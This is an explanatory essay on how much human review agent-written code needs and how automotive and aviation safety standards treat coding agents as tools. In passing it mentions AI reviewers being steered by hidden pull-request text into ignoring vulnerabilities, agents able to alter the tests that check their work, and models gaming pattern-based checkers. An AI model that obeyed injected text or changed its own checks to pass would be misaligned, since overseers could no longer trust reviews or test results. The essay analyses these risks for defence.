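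Anyone who can merge a policy file into a project's default branch can turn the system on. In a company like Bashi AI, that would include the agents. The policy file should therefore be among the first files that only people can approve.

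## Do engineers still have to read the code?

A record can prove that a person approved a change without showing whether they read it. Reviewing a colleague's change used to mean reading it, usually line by line. Now that agents write most of the code at some companies, engineers and researchers disagree about which changes a person still needs to read.

### Four positions

The traditional position is that a person should read every change. The business-software company Salesforce calls this its "second-pair-of-eyes guarantee". Appajodu and Boyapati, in *Scaling Code Reviews*, warn that the company's reviewers miss vulnerabilities and design faults when they can't keep up, and they don't think AI review is enough by itself. The best reason to read everything is that a reader can notice a problem nobody thought to test for. An engineer who reads the online shop's order limit might realise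 that it will also block the telephone staff, who enter hundreds of orders a day from one account.

Others want people to read only the risky changes, because attention is limited. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* cites a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco by the toolmaker SmartBear, which found that reviewers caught far fewer defects once they read more than 200 to 400 lines in one sitting, or more than about 500 lines an hour. A developer quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) went from committing a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 with agents. At 500 lines an hour, a colleague would need 20 to 40 hours a week to read them. Meta's RADAR system sorts changes with a risk model (*RADAR at Meta*, 2026), and Anthropic's Claude Code team does something similar.

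A third group wants machines to read the code while people review the intent and the evidence. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) reports no longer reading code. Bronsdon sets the task and its limits, agents produce and check the evidence, and another model answers Bronsdon's questions about anything unusual. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends a milder approach to customers, in which every pull request gets the same automated review and people consider whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. Compilers are a precedent for this shift. Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand, and they stopped checking each one after compilers began generating them.

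Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, goes furthest in *The End of Code Review*, arguing that agents should replace mandatory human inspection.

All four camps would have someone examine a change to the brake controller. Bronsdon makes an exception for critical infrastructure and code that could endanger lives. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. The camps disagree mostly about changes like the one to the order limit, which make up most of the work at an ordinary software company.

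### The case against human review

Monperrus lists the purposes of code review as finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes, and argues that agents can serve all of them faster and more cheaply than people. Agents can read the whole file, the tests and the history of each function, while a person often sees only the changed lines. They can also fix a fault and rerun the tests instead of leaving a comment. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and a pull request often waits more than a day for useful feedback. Reviews also find fewer bugs than people assume. Monperrus cites a 2015 Microsoft paper, which concluded that reviews there rarely caught deep faults in logic and were mainly useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

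Many companies now have agents write code and people review it, an arrangement Monperrus calls a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines with a subtle error that reviewers won't see, and they approve the change because it looks right and the tests pass. As agents write faster, the review queue grows and people read more hurriedly. Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change and call a person only if it is uncertain or the change exceeds a set level of risk.

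The argument about scale is hard to dispute, but the evidence that agents review well is weaker. Monperrus presents no new experiment and cites studies from 2022 and 2023 to show that AI review comments match those written by people. Models have improved so much since then that these studies probably understate what agents can do, but they can't show that agents now catch what a careful engineer would. Monperrus also relies on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported faults in Python projects. Those agents start with a description of the fault, whereas a reviewer has to notice it without one.

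Monperrus also claims that review stops being an independent check when an agent writes the code. This seems backwards, because a human reviewer is more independent of the agent than another agent is. The real problem is that the reviewer may lack the time or knowledge to judge the agent's work. A company can address that by having the agent make smaller changes or explain them better, as well as by removing the reviewer.

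Monperrus concedes that AI reviewers, unlike people, can be manipulated by text hidden in a pull request that tells them to ignore a vulnerability. There is no complete defence against this yet, and it matters most for open-source projects, where strangers can propose changes. Monperrus is more dismissive of the objection that agents can't judge a system's overall design, replying that human reviewers rarely do so either and that design documents and separate architecture reviews are a better place for it. That is fair, provided the company holds those reviews.

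### How Anthropic reviews its code

Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day into its monorepo, a large shared code repository, in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, Willison (2026) reports a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. If each change took five minutes to read, reading 30,000 would take more than 300 people a full working day. Automatic builds and tests do most of the checking instead, using about 25 million copies of the code a day, or roughly 800 for every merged change.

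Anthropic also runs its automated reviewer in every repository. It introduced the reviewer to customers in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, after code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and customers reported that many pull requests were only skimmed. The share of Anthropic's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, though the post doesn't report how many of those comments prevented a fault. People still decided whether to approve pull requests at the time.

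The Claude Code team has published a more detailed account of its own review. Its product has a separate repository, and Claude writes about 90% of the code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Osmani and Lunt, follows a change from the engineer's computer to the user:

| Stage | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Run the tests and build; a second agent reviews the change | Direct the work |
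| On the pull request | Run the required tests; look for bugs and security flaws | Approve, if the risk calls for it |
| In the merge queue | Run the checks again on the latest shared code | Nothing, normally |
| After the merge | Release the change gradually | Use it inside Anthropic first, watch for trouble and undo it if necessary |

The tests therefore run at least three times before a merge. During the automated review, several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and the findings that pass the vote are listed in order of severity. A failed test or an open finding blocks the merge. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change.

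Some changes always need human review. In July, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison that code owners manually review every change to the product's core, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives (*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, 2026). Claude increasingly reviews the outer layers alone. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's reply to the team's account, billing, the automatic updater and the files that control testing also need human approval, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

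The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. For those changes, it gives up the review by a second person that Salesforce wants to keep.

Wu said it took more than six months to get this far. At first people reviewed everything. Once the automated reviewer was catching every issue in certain files, the team stopped requiring human review there. After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to the reviewer's test cases. This is a sensible way to build trust, but "every issue" can only mean every issue somebody found. Once people stop reading a file, the team learns about the reviewer's mistakes mainly from faults that cause visible trouble. Having an engineer read a random sample of the changes merged without human review would help find the others.

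From June to September, merged pull requests more than doubled while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. With exactly twice the merges and a 40% lower share, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total. The revert rate also excludes faults that nobody notices or that the team fixes with a new change. Anthropic released several new models during these months, so better code from those models may explain part of the improvement.

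Automated review has also created new work. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and the automated reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) adds that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. When Anthropic built its new version control system, engineers had to stop Claude from complicating the design in response to hypothetical problems that AI reviewers had raised. A person who finds no bugs may therefore still be useful for deciding which findings to ignore.

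### Larger review loads elsewhere

At Salesforce, the amount of code grew by about 30%, and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Review time rose from quarter to quarter, except for the largest pull requests, where it levelled off or fell. Appajodu and Boyapati took this as a sign that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with the largest changes.

Salesforce built a system called Prizm to make code review easier. It groups related edits by purpose, so an engineer could see the order limit's counter next to the error message that customers get, even if they are in distant files. It also shows past defects and the original work item, and flags risky lines with an explanation. People still approve the change. Salesforce reports that early users found this kind of review workable at scale, but it gives no defect figures from before and after Prizm's introduction,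 so its account is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that Prizm solves it.

Honeycomb, which sells software for observing live systems, still has a person approve every change. Its merges on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026, according to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. By June, AI had written or helped write at least 82.6% of new lines. Incidents rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. Incidents per change were lower than before in the first quarter and slightly higher in the second. Honeycomb concludes that incidents grow roughly in line with changes.

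None of the incidents was as dramatic as a deleted database. Honeycomb credits its reviews for this, along with barriers between components, restricted access and switches that turn new features off. Still, the extra incidents strained the teams that handled them, and Honeycomb is now adding automated checks before the merge. It is also open to automatic approval once it has written down its rules, made its tests faster and linked live behaviour to the change that caused it.

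Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has gone further and was approving 19.2% of pull requests automatically by April 2026. Its downtime from faulty changes had fallen by 35% while it released software twice as often. Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend (the part that runs on servers), compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. Honeycomb points out that people may be getting the harder changes. The figures also compare who wrote the changes, so they don't show whether AI or human reviewers catch more problems.

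Commercial interests affect several of these accounts. Anthropic sells Claude Code, which increases the number of changes, and *Claude Ship*, which reviews them. Honeycomb's list of what a company needs before it can automate approval includes the kind of product Honeycomb sells. But Honeycomb also published an unflattering incident count, which makes its account more credible than most.

Together, the figures don't favour any of the four positions. At Honeycomb, incidents grew with the number of changes despite human approvals, but there might have been more incidents without them. The Claude Code team did well with people reading less of the code, but it also had new models, gradual releases and a quick way to undo mistakes.

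### Do AI reviewers miss what AI authors miss?

The Claude Code team describes a review process in which every reviewer is Claude, which also writes most of the code. The developer who blogs as paddo objects that five copies of Claude share any blind spot Claude has, so their votes are not independent.

To test this, paddo looked at 51 reviews from September and October 2026 in which Codex, Grok or Gemini examined a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the other model found at least one new bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out. Another let a user read other users' files. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

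The numbers are rough, as paddo admits. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious bugs, and some of the bugs entered the code after Claude's review. Paddo also had no second review by Claude for comparison, which might have found some of the same bugs. A separate experiment gives better evidence of shared blind spots, although it concerns writing code rather than reviewing it. In four attempts at the same change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests every time, while Gemini 4 Argon always passed them.

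Supporters of machine review mostly accept the objection. Bronsdon recommends a second model from another family, and Monperrus suggests requiring several agents, possibly based on different models, to agree. This should help, but different models can still fail together, as they did in the five-model experiment that Ghanem cites and on one of paddo's changes, where no model from any company passed.

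A human reviewer might also catch what the models miss, but it is unclear how often. Anthropic's paid testers did far worse than a classifier, but they were judging single commands during a task, while a code reviewer can see the whole change and run it.

A fairer comparison would plant faults in agent-written changes and have engineers, the model that wrote the changes and a different model each review them. Which faults each reviewer caught would matter more than how many. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80 of 100 faults and an engineer catches 20. She adds nothing if the AI also caught all of her 20, but if it missed 10 of them, she halves the number of faults that get through.

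### Can tests and monitors replace reading?

People who review only intent and evidence rely on the evidence being right. Ferris and Bonilla report that Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) found that experienced developers control agents by writing prompts, approving plans and validating results. These developers have the expertise to recognise a bad plan or a weak test, which the person Ferris and Bonilla studied lacked.

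Ferris and Bonilla's case study follows an operator with no formal training in software engineering. She used coding agents to build and run a healthcare practice's platform for scheduling, payroll and help with taking notes. She could not realistically read the code. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice, in June and August 2026, and compared her account with six months of project records.

She described each feature, then approved or revised the agent's plan before it wrote any code. After the tests, a separate agent reviewed the change without seeing the earlier conversation. She then tried the feature in a private test version and decided whether to release it. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question and compared their answers. The agents never had access to the live data.

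She also didn't trust tests just because they passed, so she tested them by having known faults put back into the software to see whether the matching test would fail. By the end, the project's checks covered 69 of 84 items on outside lists of security concerns that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. That is impressive for someone who couldn't read the code, but Ferris and Bonilla stress that it doesn't show the platform was secure.

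This approach worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. It worked less well for things she could learn about only from other software:

- Several backup monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- One audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. With 100 checks, if 20 never ran and the other 80 passed, a report like this would show 100%.
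- One monitor mistook a long-running task for a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

An experienced engineer who read the backup monitor's code would probably have noticed that it never tested a backup. The operator could have found the same problem without reading the code, by trying to restore a backup, but she would have had to know to try this. Her reviewing agents might not have suggested it, since they came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code.

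The case also shows the limits of comparing agents to compilers. A compiler translates precise instructions, and people have developed test suites and even mathematical proofs to check the translation. An agent must guess what an incomplete request means, and it can change the tests meant to check its work. Engineers who read less code should probably spend some of the time they save reading the tests and monitors, because all the other evidence depends on them.

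Tests can also be sound and still not capture the intent. Every test of the shop's order limit could pass even though the limit stops the telephone staff from working, because nobody wrote down that they share an account. An engineer might catch this by reading the code, but might catch it sooner by trying the change on last week's real orders. The engineers at Bashi AI also found review most useful when they tested a change against something outside the change itself.

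The evidence comes from one operator and one platform, and she may have described her own system too favourably. Ferris and Bonilla also can't say whether her methods led to fewer defects than another approach would have.

### Can someone who hasn't read the code step in later?

Reading a change also teaches an engineer how the software works, which she may need to know when it breaks. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them.

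In one experiment, 54 computer-science students had up to 50 minutes to build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only general help and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. Afterwards, the students answered twelve questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed. They then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, and this time everyone had only the chatbot.

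Students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but their comprehension of it was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, a gap that researchers conventionally call large. On the later task, the agent group did only slightly better than the other group, although it had started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse.

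How students reviewed the agent's work seemed to matter. Those who accepted its edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let edits through by typing the next request. But the groups had only seven and six students, and the first group already knew more about web programming. Even the first group scored below the average of the students who wrote the code themselves.

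The experiment therefore raises problems for both sides. Monperrus expects agents to spread knowledge by explaining changes when they merge them, but the agent in the experiment summarised its edits and its users still learned less. Those who want people to read every change can't assume that reading, especially hurried reading, restores the understanding people used to get from writing the code.

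The students worked on a small game with an old model and didn't know that questions would follow, so professionals may do better on their own products. The students also had to do the later task without the agent, while an engineer repairing the order limit can usually ask an agent how it works, which helps as long as the agent is right. Honeycomb reports that AI sometimes found the cause of an incident quickly and sometimes sent engineers after "a confident, wrong answer". An engineer who has never read the code will find it harder to tell whether the AI's answer is right.

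According to InfoQ, Anthropic says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code. This was already true of most large software before agents, and companies managed because somebody understood each part. The Claude Code team still has such people for the core of its product, but it is less clear who would understand the outer layers that Claude writes and reviews alone. If a part is easy to switch off or replace, it may be acceptable that nobody understands it. For each of the other parts, a company could make one engineer responsible for understanding it and occasionally ask her to make a small change without an agent, such as switching an order limit from hourly to daily. If she can't, she needs to spend more time with the code, whether or not she approves every change to it.

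## What do safety standards require when agents do the engineering?

An online shop can choose how closely to check its agents' work, but a supplier of brake controllers must satisfy ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The standard requires the supplier to justify its trust in the software tools used in a project.

The tools aren't installed in the car, but their faults can still affect it. A faulty compiler might introduce an error by dropping a safety check from the brake software, even though the source code is correct. A faulty test program might fail to reveal an error by reporting that the brakes respond in time when they don't.

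### How ISO 26262 rates a tool

The team first rates the tool's impact as TI1 if it can argue that a malfunction could not introduce or hide an error, and as TI2 otherwise. The team then rates its confidence that the rest of the process will prevent or catch the tool's errors as TD1 (high), TD2 (medium) or TD3 (anything lower). Together, these ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
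|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Qualification is formal evidence that a tool is fit for its use. TCL1 tools do not need it, but Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* explains that it is mandatory for TCL2 and TCL3 tools.

The standard offers four ways to qualify a tool: pointing to its past use, evaluating how its maker developed it, validating it, or developing it to a safety standard. The choice depends partly on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D for the most serious hazards. For TCL3 tools, slides by Pappler, of the testing company TÜV SÜD, list past use and evaluation of the development process as highly recommended at ASIL A and B. At C and D, the highly recommended methods are validation and development to a safety standard.

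The level applies to a particular use of a tool, so the same tool can have several levels. *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)* (Guo, 2022) gives the example of a simulator. Its impact is TI1 if engineers use it for a quick look before they test everything on real hardware, and TI2 if it replaces some of the hardware tests. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* therefore calls it misleading to advertise that a tool has "achieved" a certain level.

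### An agent that writes code and one that writes tests

Both kinds of agent have an impact of TI2, because an agent that rewrites the brake controller's pressure function can introduce a fault, and an agent that writes the response tests can fail to reveal one. Their levels then depend on what happens to their output. The ratings below are illustrative, and an assessor might disagree with them.

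| Agent's task | What happens to the output | Detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code | Engineers review it; other people's tests and a qualified analyser check it | TD1 | TCL1 |
| Write code | The same agent writes the tests; an engineer skims both | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Write tests | An engineer compares them with the requirement and plants faults to see if they fail | TD1 or TD2 | TCL1 or TCL2 |
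| Write tests | The team runs them and looks only at the results | TD3 | TCL3 |

Bad tests are harder to notice than bad code. Faulty code may fail a test or behave oddly on the test rig, but a test that starts its timer too late passes, and a missing test produces no result. The test-writing agent may therefore need closer checks than the coding agent, even though its output never goes into the car.

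The two ratings also depend on each other. A team might rate its coding agent TD1 because good tests would catch the agent's errors. If the team later lets an agent write those tests, it has to rate the coding agent again, even though the coding agent hasn't changed.

### The safety case rests on the checks

If engineers check everything an agent produces, the agent may be TCL1 and need no qualification. Guo suggests a similar route for open-source tools that nobody has qualified. Suppose a team trains an image-recognition model and tests it on only 500 images. The tests may not reveal a malfunction in the training tool, so the tool is TCL3. With far more test images, the team could rate the same tool TCL1.

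This is a legitimate use of the standard. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1* describes the standard's aim as a process in which people can be confident that tools neither introduce errors nor miss them. But this use means that the checks, rather than the agent, must be shown to be reliable. The standard doesn't quantify "high confidence", and Siemens calls the detection rating subjective.

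The evidence on human review in the previous section doesn't by itself support a team's claim to TD1 on the basis that engineers review all output. The team would have a better argument if it reported how many planted faults its engineers and tools caught.

The tool confidence level also doesn't depend on how often a tool makes mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a year, 20 of them contain a safety-relevant error, and the checks catch 90% of those. Two errors get through. At 5,000 changes a year, with the same error rate and checks, ten get through, but the level stays the same. The method suits compilers, which rarely make mistakes, better than agents, which make them regularly. A company that uses agents should probably set a limit on how many errors it expects the checks to miss, as well as rating the tool.

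### Why a changing model is hard to qualify

If the checks are not good enough for TCL1, the company has to qualify the agent, and each of the four methods is hard to apply. Past use counts only if it was comparable to the planned use, and few companies have years of experience with one version of a model. AI companies generally don't develop their models to automotive safety standards, and outsiders can't easily evaluate the development process they do use.

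The remaining option is validation. A compiler normally translates the same source code the same way every time, so a large test suite provides good evidence of how a fixed version will behave. An agent may answer the same request differently each time. It also accepts almost any request in ordinary language, so it is hard to say which cases a test suite would have to cover.

Updates make agents harder to qualify. In *The Qualification of Software Tools*, Bagnara lists what a team has to record before qualification, including the tool, its configuration, its use and the environment in which it runs. For an agent, the configuration would plausibly include the model version, the instruction files and the other tools it can call. Siemens rejects certificates that claim to cover all future versions of a tool, because a new version requires at least a review of the reasons for trusting it. An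 agent whose provider replaces the model every few months would need that review each time.

A company can avoid surprise updates by running its own copy of a model with downloadable weights. It could then keep one version for the life of a project, though it would miss later improvements. Siemens advises customers to make sure that a vendor keeps its qualification evidence for 20 years after release, which is much easier for a stored model than for an online service. However, a model that stays the same can still give varying answers.

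The usual reply is that the model doesn't need to be qualified, because qualified compilers, analysers and tests can check each result. This is a good reply for properties those tools can measure. If a test rig correctly measures the brakes' whole response time as 118 milliseconds, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the code. But the team then has to establish that the rig, the analyser and the tests can be trusted and cover what matters.

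### High scores for the wrong reason

AUMOVIO's coding assistant shows how a check can mislead. AWS and AUMOVIO built it for C and C++, the main languages of car software. A general AI model in the engineer's editor plans the task, prompts her for missing inputs such as a requirements document, and passes the work to specialised models. According to AWS's *AUMOVIO Boosts Software Development with an Agentic Coding Assistant*, one version changes the code on the engineer's computer and then prompts her to confirm the change.

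In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had several models write 822 functions that already existed in AUMOVIO's products. They then counted violations of custom coding and architecture rules inspired by the industry standards MISRA and AUTOSAR. The coding rules cover things like checking memory limits, and the architecture rules cover how parts of the software fit together. The figures are the companies' own and show the average number of violations per function.

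| Author of the code | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained further on selected AUMOVIO code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

Zinovyeva and colleagues reject the conclusion that models write better C code than the engineers whose work is already in production, even though every model scores better on their checkers. The checkers search the text of a single function for patterns, such as a test that a pointer (a reference to a place in memory) is valid before the code uses it. Engineers often leave this test out because another part of the program already guarantees that the pointer is valid. The checkers don't examine that other part, so they count the missing test as a violation.

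The models add such tests almost everywhere, which improves their score without necessarily making the code safer. In a brake controller, the extra tests take up memory and make it harder to work out the software's worst-case running time. The models' prompts also included the rules that the checkers would apply.

Zinovyeva and colleagues accept such checkers as a quick filter but say that production use requires established analysers. A better analyser would avoid many of the false alarms. The experiment didn't test whether the generated code compiled, passed its tests or met its requirements.

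AWS describes the assistant less carefully, quoting AUMOVIO's Amir Namazi as saying that it ensures compliance with automotive standards. Namazi also co-wrote *Generation and Verification*, which says that the scores do not measure compliance. AWS adds two anecdotes from an early trial with a general model, in which the assistant halved the size of a very large file and fixed in minutes a bug that had taken a senior developer five days. In the same trial, it often duplicated functions already in AUMOVIO's libraries.

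### Who controls the check?

Independent verification means that whoever checks the work is separate from whoever produced it. For its most demanding reviews of safety documents, ISO 26262 requires a reviewer who is independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority. These rules cover people and departments, so they don't settle whether a second AI model counts as independent.

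Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that a model is poorly suited to judge whether its own code needs further checking. AUMOVIO's assistant therefore has separate tools for generating, editing and verifying code. The agent can run the verification tool, and the engineer can run it at any time on any code, including code that a person wrote.

This gives the engineer control over when the check happens. The check is less independent, because it applies the same rules that the models receive before they write the code. If the rules omit a hazard, both the code and the check may miss it. A second model from the same family may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, as Zinovyeva and colleagues warn. They cite a 2026 study by Mitropoulos and colleagues, in which the way someone described a change swayed AI security reviews. A reviewing agent should therefore probably start from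 the requirement and the code, without the writing agent's explanation.

Nine AUMOVIO developers tried the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. The paper presents verification as the most-used tool, but it led by only one vote, with four against three each for generating and editing. The finding that developers also used verification on existing human-written code is more informative. Five of the nine said the assistant's code met the rules most of the time, and one said it always did. Four used the assistant daily and four rarely. The developers were volunteers, and nobody recorded how much of the generated code they kept.

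AUMOVIO's next step after the assistant was to have several agents check quality, according to John's *AUMOVIO improves quality of automotive software at scale*. Woven by Toyota, the car maker's software company, has made a similar change in how it fixes MISRA violations. In early experiments, a single general model automatically resolved about half of them, according to Woven by Toyota's *Agentic AI for a Zero Accident Future*, but its output included no reasons for the fixes and no indication of their reliability. The company now divides the work among agents that write, review and evaluate the fixes. This should make a fix easier for an engineer to judge, but adding agents does not by itself make the check independent.

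### Aviation's rules

The main guidance for aircraft software, DO-178C, similarly requires a tool to be qualified if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A companion document, DO-330, sets out what qualification involves at five levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5.

Unlike ISO 26262, aviation standards treat a tool that can introduce an error more strictly than one that can only miss an error. An agent that wrote the most critical flight software without anyone verifying the result would need Tool Qualification Level 1 (TQL-1), which requires the tool to be developed roughly as rigorously as the flight software. No current language model comes close to meeting this requirement. A tool that can only miss errors usually needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if a team also relies on it to justify skipping other checks on the most critical software.

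In practice, the standards in both industries push companies towards verifying what an agent produces. But setting less strict requirements for testing tools seems less safe when an agent writes the tests. The aviation rules partly make up for this by requiring people to review test cases. A team that dropped the review because it trusted the agent would face the stricter requirements.

### Guidance still in preparation

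The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, before coding agents existed. ISO is revising Part 8, which contains the rules on tools, and the comment period on a working draft ended in March 2026. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) estimated that the new edition would come out in 2027 at the earliest and listed AI among the topics that edition needs to cover.

More general guidance exists on using AI as a development tool. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI systems that help design or develop safety functions, as well as AI inside the product, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. A series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is due to follow. BSI, the British standards body, describes its scope as including the use of AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions". The comment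 period for the third part of the series, which will contain examples, closed in April 2026.

Until these documents appear, companies have to fit agents into rules written for compilers and test programs. Suppliers are optimistic about this. In Electronic Design's *Agentic AI Workflows* (2026), the toolmaker TASKING says agents with a human in the loop can speed up verification without compromising certification. That is plausible, but it depends on which of the agents' errors the human can catch.

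### Schaeffler's generated tests

Schaeffler uses AI to draft test cases, the task where errors are hardest to notice. In its workbench, a model uses the requirements to draft a list of features, then the conditions to test, and finally complete test cases. The engineer can correct and save the results at each step. This is sensible because an engineer who notices a missing feature early doesn't have to find the missing tests later.

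According to AWS's *How Schaeffler uses generative AI to accelerate automotive software testing*, an experienced engineer needed 820 hours to prepare tests for 837 requirements by hand and needs 265 with the new system. AWS describes this as a gain of "up to 60 percent", although the reduction in hours is 68%. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure only time.

The time per requirement fell from about 59 minutes to 19. AWS also says a requirement typically needs three to five test cases, which would leave four to six minutes per test case, including the engineer's review. That may be enough for simple tests, but it isn't much for a test of emergency braking.

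A reviewer has to notice when a test is vaguer than the requirement it checks, as in AWS's own example. An adaptive cruise control must keep at least two seconds behind the car ahead, but the sample test, in which the car ahead suddenly slows down, expects only "a safe following distance". Two engineers could run this test, see a gap of 1.5 seconds and disagree about whether the car had passed. AWS probably simplified the example for readers, but a model can easily write a vague test like this, and an engineer in a hurry could approve it.

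AWS says the new process makes human error much less likely, but it doesn't report how many faults engineers found and missed in the drafts. Schaeffler would need those numbers to justify a high detection rating. It could get them by planting faults in the drafts, such as missing or vague tests.

### AI4SDV's targets

The European research project AI4SDV is trying to automate much more of the process. More than 50 companies and research institutes are building an open set of AI tools for vehicle software, for tasks from generating code and tests to finding faults in a system's architecture. The goal is for AI to eventually support up to 80% of engineering tasks, according to idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026). The project also aims to cut errors in the first complete versions of functions by more than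 30%.

The German research institute Fraunhofer IESE is responsible for part of the safety work. It is studying how AI can extract safety knowledge from standards, help analyse the effects of a change, and link the parts of a safety case (the structured argument that a product is safe). Engineers are supposed to review and correct the AI's results, and the institute is also studying how they can do this well.

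Jan Reich, who heads safety engineering at the institute, says that faster development is of little use if the safety case lags months behind. AI could help with the paperwork, but if it also drafts the argument that its own output is safe, engineers must also check that argument. A 30% reduction in early errors would be welcome, but AI4SDV would have better evidence about safety if it also measured how many errors get past the final checks.
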